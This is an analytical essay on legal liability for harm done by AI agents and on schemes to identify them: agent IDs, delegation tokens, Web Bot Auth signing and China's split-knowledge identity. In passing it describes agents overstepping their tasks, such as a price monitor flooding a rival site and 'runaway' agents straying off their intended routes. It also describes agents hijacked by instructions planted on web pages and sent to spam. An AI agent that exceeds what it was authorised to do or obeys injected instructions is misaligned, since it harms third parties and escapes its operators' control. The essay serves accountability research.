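California Civil Code section 1714.46 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and whether they could have foreseen the harm, so the law does not make every operator liable. In the camping example, the retailer could not defend itself by saying that the price monitor acted on its own. It could argue that nobody could have expected the flood of requests, though programs that overload a slow website by retrying are a familiar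 problem.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by a senior judge, takes the view that English law reaches a similar position without a special statute. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports on the group's July statement, which is influential but does not bind courts. Employers can be liable for their employees' wrongs even when they are not at fault themselves, but this rule does not extend to an AI system's own acts. The operator can instead be negligent for failing to supervise the system. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) discusses whether a third party's misuse, or an autonomous act by the AI, could break the chain of causation between the defendant and the harm. The operator of a hijacked agent would probably argue that the hijacking broke the chain.

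Other countries are still working out their rules. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, treating them as Google's own. But Sardianos and colleagues note that the European Commission has withdrawn a proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove causation.

### Should operators be liable regardless of intent?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders see the German ruling as a good model. In the passage of *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) that Willison quotes, they argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company would be liable for mistakes by human writers it hired, so letting it escape liability when it uses AI would reward it for replacing them. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman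 Maggy Krell's office, makes a similar case for accountability in support of California's law.

The limits of the evidence are another argument against requiring victims to prove intent. The operator controls most of the files that could reveal their intentions, so such a requirement would give operators a reason to keep poor records. Some acts will also stay in the indeterminate class however carefully an examiner works. Negligence is easier to prove, but Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether it is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. A victim could then suffer losses with no one at fault.

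The case against holding operators responsible is that they may have little control over what goes wrong. A small business can choose an agent's instructions and permissions, but it did not train the model and can't inspect it. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UK taskforce thinks developers are more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that the most important gaps in US law concern developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

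Liability regardless of intent also makes a mistaken attribution more harmful. If a thief uses someone's key, the key's owner could have to pay for harm done by an agent they never ran, unless the rule first requires proof that they were its operator. Criminal liability would be worse, and the Ninth Circuit worried that Amazon's reading of the hacking law could make ordinary users of AI agents criminals.

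US politicians have not settled on an approach to liability. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, although experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. In October, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

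It seems fairer to treat compensation and punishment differently. An operator who benefits from an agent can reasonably be asked to pay for the damage it does, and can insure against it, while a criminal conviction should require evidence of what the operator knew or intended. The rival shop could then recover its losses from the retailer without proving what anyone meant by "Don't miss any price changes". The retailer and the developer would still have a reason to examine OpenClaw's files, because they would have to decide how much of the compensation each should pay.

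## Would giving every agent an identity solve the problem?

The rival shop can claim compensation only after it finds out whose price monitor took down its website. Several groups of researchers and engineers want agents to carry identification, so that a victim could start from something better than a network address. An early proposal, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), was to give each agent an identifier that links its actions to its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. Later designs differ in what they prove, and to whom:

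| Design | What a website could verify | How far up the ladder it goes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Which run of which agent it is dealing with, and who issued the identifier | The session, and the account if the issuer kept a record | Research proposal |
| Delegation credential | That a particular user authorised the agent, and for what | The user's account, or the person if somebody checked their identity | Research proposal |
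| Signed web request | Whose key signed the request | The organisation that holds the key, which may not be the operator | Draft standard, already in use |
| Split-knowledge identity | That a verified person or company is behind the agent | The person or company, but only for a legal authority | Built in China, voluntary |

### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one conversation or run for one user. The ID would combine a unique string with other information, such as safety documents or a list of past incidents. The company that runs the system would issue the ID and could keep a private record of the customer's account.

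Someone who receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the named issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures deal with the first two. The third is harder to confirm, because a criminal could copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. The recipient also has to trust the issuer, an issue the paper mostly sets aside.

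In one of the paper's examples, an agent that makes scam phone calls creates several helpers, perhaps at different AI companies. Each helper gives the telephone service an ID linked to the original agent's. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the scammer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could also trace network addresses, so IDs might only save them time. The scammer could also avoid IDs by running the agents at home or choosing a company that doesn't issue them.

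An agent's ID alone isn't enough to identify who runs it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "identity binding" for checking somebody's legal identity and linking it to an agent. They compare this to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities look up a driver through a registry. The name need not be public, since an intermediary could hold it and release it when a court needs it, much as internet providers do with their customers' names.

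The same paper gives a good reason to be wary of certificates that vouch for an agent's behaviour. TrustArc certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. Dishonest businesses may have had more use for a certificate than honest ones. A badge for identified agents could attract dishonest operators for the same reason.

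### Credentials that name the user

A delegation credential would show who gave an agent its authority. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, base theirs on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. It uses three tokens, which are small signed files:

- The user's ID token comes from an identity provider and describes the user.
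- The agent-ID token describes the agent.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends.

A website that trusts the identity provider could check that its visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific user, and that the user gave it permission for the task. In the camping example, the developer might sign a token that lets her agent read tent prices until the end of the month. If the agent then posted a review of the rival shop, the token would be evidence that she hadn't authorised it. The token would be much weaker evidence about whether she had authorised the flood of requests, because she had allowed the agent to read prices.

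How much the credential proves about the user depends on the identity provider. South and colleagues would accept an email account as the user's identity, which proves as little here as it does at a model vendor. A government digital ID would identify a natural person. The user could also choose a credential that reveals only selected facts, such as that they are a real person, but then the website would need someone else's help to identify them.

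### One signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth, a method for signing web requests, has got furthest in practice. It relies on pairs of keys: the owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The current draft is by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, who work at Cloudflare and Google. Suppose the developer had run her price monitor on a hosted browser service that signs its agents' requests:

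1. The browser service creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard address on its website.
2. The agent asks for a page of tent prices. The service's software lists what the signature will cover, which must include either the shop's domain name or the full address of the page. It adds the current time, an expiry time, the key's identifier and the label "web-bot-auth". It should also add a random number that it uses only once.
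3. The software signs all this with the private key and attaches the signature to the request, normally along with the address of the directory.
4. The shop's server, or a company that filters traffic for the shop, gets the public key from the directory unless it already has a copy.
5. The server checks the signature and the times, and may check that it hasn't seen the random number before. The result is "verified", "invalid" or, if the server couldn't get enough information, "unverified".

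By verifying a signature, the shop can trace the act to a key, and the directory's domain name then identifies an organisation. If a company signs requests from its own crawler, that organisation is the operator. In this case, it is only the browser service. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* confirms that when users direct an agent, the platform it runs on signs the requests. The draft also forbids tying a signing key to a specific human, so by design it does not identify the developer.

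The shop would still be much better off, because it would know at once which company to ask. If the browser service and the shop had both kept the random number, the service could look up the exact session without a planted marker. But the draft doesn't require the service to keep that number, and a separate company may host the model.

A signature can prove less than it seems to. If it covers only the shop's domain name, it doesn't show which page the agent asked for. Unless the shop checks the random number, someone who captures the signature can use it to request other pages until it expires. One example signature in the draft stays valid for just over three hours. Keys also change, and an example key in the draft lasts 30 days. A website that may need to prove something later should save the public key with its log.

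### China's split-knowledge identity

A system in China would identify the person behind an agent while hiding the name from the websites it visits. In He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, the agent's principal is the person or company legally responsible for it. Two government agencies each hold half of the link between the agent and a human principal:

| Who | What they know | What they don't know |
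|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and a reference number | Which agents the person has |
| State Information Center | The same reference number, and the agents linked to it | The person's name |
| China's internet registry, CNNIC | The agent's public address | Both the name and the reference number |
| Websites and other services | The agent's address, and proof that it has a verified principal | Both the name and the reference number |

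The person first passes an identity check with the ministry, including a face scan. The ministry gives the State Information Center a reference number without a name. The center then issues a credential for each agent the person links. When an agent uses a service that requires identification, it presents a new proof based on its credential, and the service keeps a copy.

To trace the agent, a legal authority orders the center to disclose the reference number, then orders the ministry to match it to a name. Only that authority ever has both the center's record and the ministry's. For a company, the official business register replaces the ministry in the identity check.

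The split protects people against a data leak or a corrupt employee at either agency. He and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't protect them against the state, which can lawfully order both agencies to disclose what they hold. They add that the person traced isn't told, and that no oversight body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check the trace from start to finish. They also concede that a cryptographic design, in which several key-holders must cooperate to reveal a name, would resist abuse better, though the state would probably appoint the key-holders too.

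Victims can't identify the operator themselves and have to persuade an authority to start a trace. He and colleagues defend this because any method that let victims unmask people would also let nosy companies do the same. The restriction is reasonable for a minor nuisance, but a small shop may struggle to get the police to investigate a night of lost sales.

People who built and run the system helped write the paper, and its first author has a commercial interest in the system. The paper predates the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and contains no measurements. It is therefore good evidence of how the system is supposed to work, but not of how often a trace would succeed or how often officials would misuse one.

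### Definite and responsible principals

Even a perfect trace can end at the wrong person. He and colleagues distinguish a *definite* principal, meaning one specific legal person, from a *responsible* one. The two differ when somebody registers an agent through a straw principal, a real person whom they pay, coerce or impersonate. The trace then correctly finds the registered person but not the one who gave the agent its orders.

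The paper predicts a black market in verified identities, since other real-name systems have produced one. Its design makes straw principals cheap, because each person passes the identity check only once and can then link any number of agents. If a criminal paid someone 500 yuan to pass the check and then linked 1,000 agents, the borrowed identity would cost half a yuan per agent. Repeating the check for every agent would raise the price, but it would also burden honest users.

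He and colleagues also state that nobody can frame an innocent principal for an act they did not authorise. This claim is too strong, because their own account of straw principals includes identity theft. A thief who copied an agent's private key could also sign as that agent. The paper mostly leaves out this risk by assuming that the principal's device is secure.

In terms of the attribution ladder, the system can identify a natural person without establishing who is responsible. To find that out, investigators would have to ask the registered person who recruited them, follow the payments, or examine the machine that ran the agent.

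### How many agents identify themselves?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents:

| What the documentation showed | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No stated practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| A stable name and a published list of network addresses, so that websites can check it | 7 |
| Requests designed to look like those of an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
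| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

The AI Agent Index did not test the agents' behaviour, and companies commented substantively on only four of its 30 entries. Some agents may therefore identify themselves even though their documentation does not mention it. The figures also describe the situation on 31 December 2025, according to the Index's *Further Details*.

Signing has spread since then. In February, Financial IT's *Fingerprint Launches Signed AI Agent Ecosystem To Identify Authorized Agentic AI* (2026) listed signed agents from OpenAI, Amazon's AgentCore, Browserbase, Manus and Anchor Browser. Google added a named agent to its list of web fetchers in March, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, reports that Shopify announced signing in May and that Google began signing its bots' requests in June. Large companies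 are willing to sign, but these announcements don't show what share of agent traffic is signed.

Fingerprint, the company behind the February list, promised that its customers could detect authorised agents "with 100% certainty". A website's operator can use a signature to establish with near certainty which platform an agent came from, but not whether the agent's user has good intentions or whether a stranger has hijacked the agent.

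### Does it pay to be honest?

Websites may treat an agent worse for giving its name. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, first under an ordinary browser's name and then under ChatGPT-User, the name of OpenAI's page fetcher. About 21% of sites refused ChatGPT-User but served the browser. Only 5.7% refused a made-up bot, and 0.5% refused a visitor calling itself Firefox. An operator who wants access therefore has good reason to make an agent look like a browser.

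Chen and colleagues conclude that honest agents suffer because they can't prove who they are. But their test agent falsely claimed to be ChatGPT, and its requests came from addresses outside the vendors' published lists. Some sites may have refused it because they detected the false claim, which would also explain why the made-up name did better than ChatGPT's.

The researchers also tried a genuine fetcher from Anthropic, which sent its requests from a published address. It retrieved 77% of the pages that had blocked their imitation. This is good evidence that proof of identity improves access. The proof here was a network address, but a signature could serve the same purpose for smaller operators, who may not have addresses of their own.

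### Which rules are in force?

Web Bot Auth isn't yet a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, approved a working group on it on 23 October 2025. According to IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group planned to submit its main specifications in April 2026 and practical guidance in August. As of 3 September, its page listed no documents for those milestones.

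The June draft, which replaced an earlier one with no formal standing, expires on 28 December unless it is renewed. A separate draft from May, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), covers a registry and information cards for the organisations that sign requests. Several companies already follow drafts like these, but nobody is required to.

The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that NIST's cybersecurity centre opened a project in 2026 on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents. They take this as a sign that official US standards are coming, but NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies unless a law or contract refers to them.

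Chinese law doesn't currently require anyone to link an agent to the national identity system, though He and colleagues expect the pressure to do so to grow as more services ask for it. The EU's AI Act can require companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out that people may still not know which AI system it is, and the notice needn't reveal who runs it.

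No general duty to register agents seems to be in force in the United States or the EU. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain incidents, and Australia plans a similar duty, but these reports are made after something has gone wrong, so they don't identify agents in advance.

### Would malicious operators register?

Criminals have no reason to register their agents honestly. BOSSAI's operator ran his attack models on his own machines, where nobody could have made him attach an ID. The usual reply is that services can restrict what agents without an ID can do. A telephone company could require one before letting software place calls, and a bank could require one for large payments.

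Agent identities work best when a service knows that the caller is software. An ordinary website first has to tell agents from human visitors, and existing behavioural tests have not been shown to detect agents built to imitate people. The IETF working group has excluded that problem from its work. A website could instead require everyone to identify themselves, but then people would lose their anonymity just to catch a few agents.

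Limiting unidentified agents is often more sensible than refusing them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file called agents.txt, in which a website would set different terms for different agents. In its example, a personal agent may read 100,000 tokens of text a day without logging in, while a subscriber's agent with a delegation token has no limit. A cap like this might have kept the camping shop's website online without anyone knowing whose agent it was. An operator could get round the cap by splitting the work among many agents, unless the website had some way to count them together.

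The example file also denies access to agents in the category "malicious-bot". No malicious operator would choose that category for its own agent, so a website would need other evidence to put an agent in it.

Requiring cryptographic proof could also have legal value. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* argues that US computer law protects technical barriers better than written policies, which bots can ignore. If a website admits only signed agents, an operator who forges a signature has bypassed a technical barrier. The website would still have to find that operator, and the forged signature might lead to someone else.

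### What if somebody steals the credential?

Agent IDs can be stolen just as API keys can, and a convincing ID may make a false accusation more damaging. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. They recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive by itself.

Short expiry times limit the use of a copied signature, but a thief with the private key can keep making new signatures until the owner notices and the owner or issuer cancels the key. In China's system, cancelled credentials stop working the next time a service checks a call. This is quick, but it also gives officials a way to shut down all of a person's agents. He and colleagues say only authorised government agencies may request this, and acknowledge that the rules for appeals are unsettled.

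A hijacked agent is harder to deal with because its credentials are genuine. If instructions on a malicious web page cause the agent to send spam, the signature will be valid and the delegation token will name the right user. The token might limit the damage if it doesn't allow the agent to send messages, but an investigator would still need the agent's own records to find out where the instructions came from.

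### Anonymity and privacy

People can have good reasons to use an agent without giving their names. A whistleblower might use one to send documents to a newspaper, or someone might ask one to research an embarrassing illness. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could discourage whistleblowing and unusual ideas, and could expose people to harassment.

An ID can threaten privacy even if it contains no name. If an agent keeps the same ID for months, websites can track it from site to site, much as advertisers track people with cookies. They may also work out whose agent it is from what it does. He et al. give the example of an agent that books one household's appointments. Their system hides the principal's name from websites, but each agent has a permanent public address that websites can use to combine their records.

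Changing IDs often would make this kind of tracking harder, but it would also make later investigations harder unless somebody kept a private list of the old IDs. That list would be a target for thieves and governments.

Signed requests reveal less about the users of a large platform, because the website sees only a key that many customers share. But if someone who runs an agent at home has to publish a key under their own domain name, every signed request may point to them, even though the draft says a key must not represent an individual.

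A rule that every agent must sign could therefore push small operators towards the big platforms. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest a service that issues IDs automatically, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use for encryption. This would make IDs easy to get, but an ID that anyone can get automatically proves little about who runs the agent.

Disclosing names only under legal process answers the privacy objection better, provided that the courts restrain whoever can demand the names. He and colleagues suggest asking whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. It makes sense for the state to hold the names if companies are the bigger threat, but people should control their own credentials if the state is. Where courts don't effectively limit the authorities, the paper advises "do not deploy escrow here". He and colleagues decline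 to say whether China passes that test.

Public names are easier to justify in narrow settings. *AICID* (2026) proposes identifiers for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, with a public record that includes the linked human operator. Scientists already put their names on their papers, so they would lose little anonymity. Requiring a public record for every agent that reads a web page would be out of proportion to the harm most of them could do.

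### Identification in advance or tracing afterwards?

Identifying agents in advance requires operators to cooperate before anything goes wrong, and it burdens everyone who runs an agent. Tracing them afterwards, through server logs or planted canaries, can work even when the operator doesn't cooperate, but each case needs a new investigation, and the records may already be gone. The approaches also overlap, since China's system registers people in advance so that the authorities can trace them later.

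OpenAI's runaway agents are a useful test of signing, because a company that had promised to sign its agents' requests would probably have done so. The requests from the agents on the German wiki apparently passed through a system OpenAI controlled. If OpenAI had signed them, the wiki's administrator could have complained to the company in May instead of deleting posts for weeks. But some agents reached websites through urlquery's browser, and some of the traffic in the Hugging Face attack came from another company's customer, so those requests would not have carried OpenAI's signature. An agent's requests can go unsigned when it departs from its intended route, which makes signing least reliable in some of the incidents where an investigator would most want it.

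Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, starting where agents can do the most damage, such as large payments and contact with people. They would still let agents without IDs use services. This seems about right, because requiring an ID to move money is a modest extension of the checks banks already make, and a website can protect itself from careless agents by capping requests, without asking for anyone's name.

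Careless operators are also the most likely to accept identification, because they have no reason to hide. With a signed request in its log, the rival shop could have contacted the browser service on the night of the flood. The service could have stopped the price monitor within minutes and told the developer in the morning.
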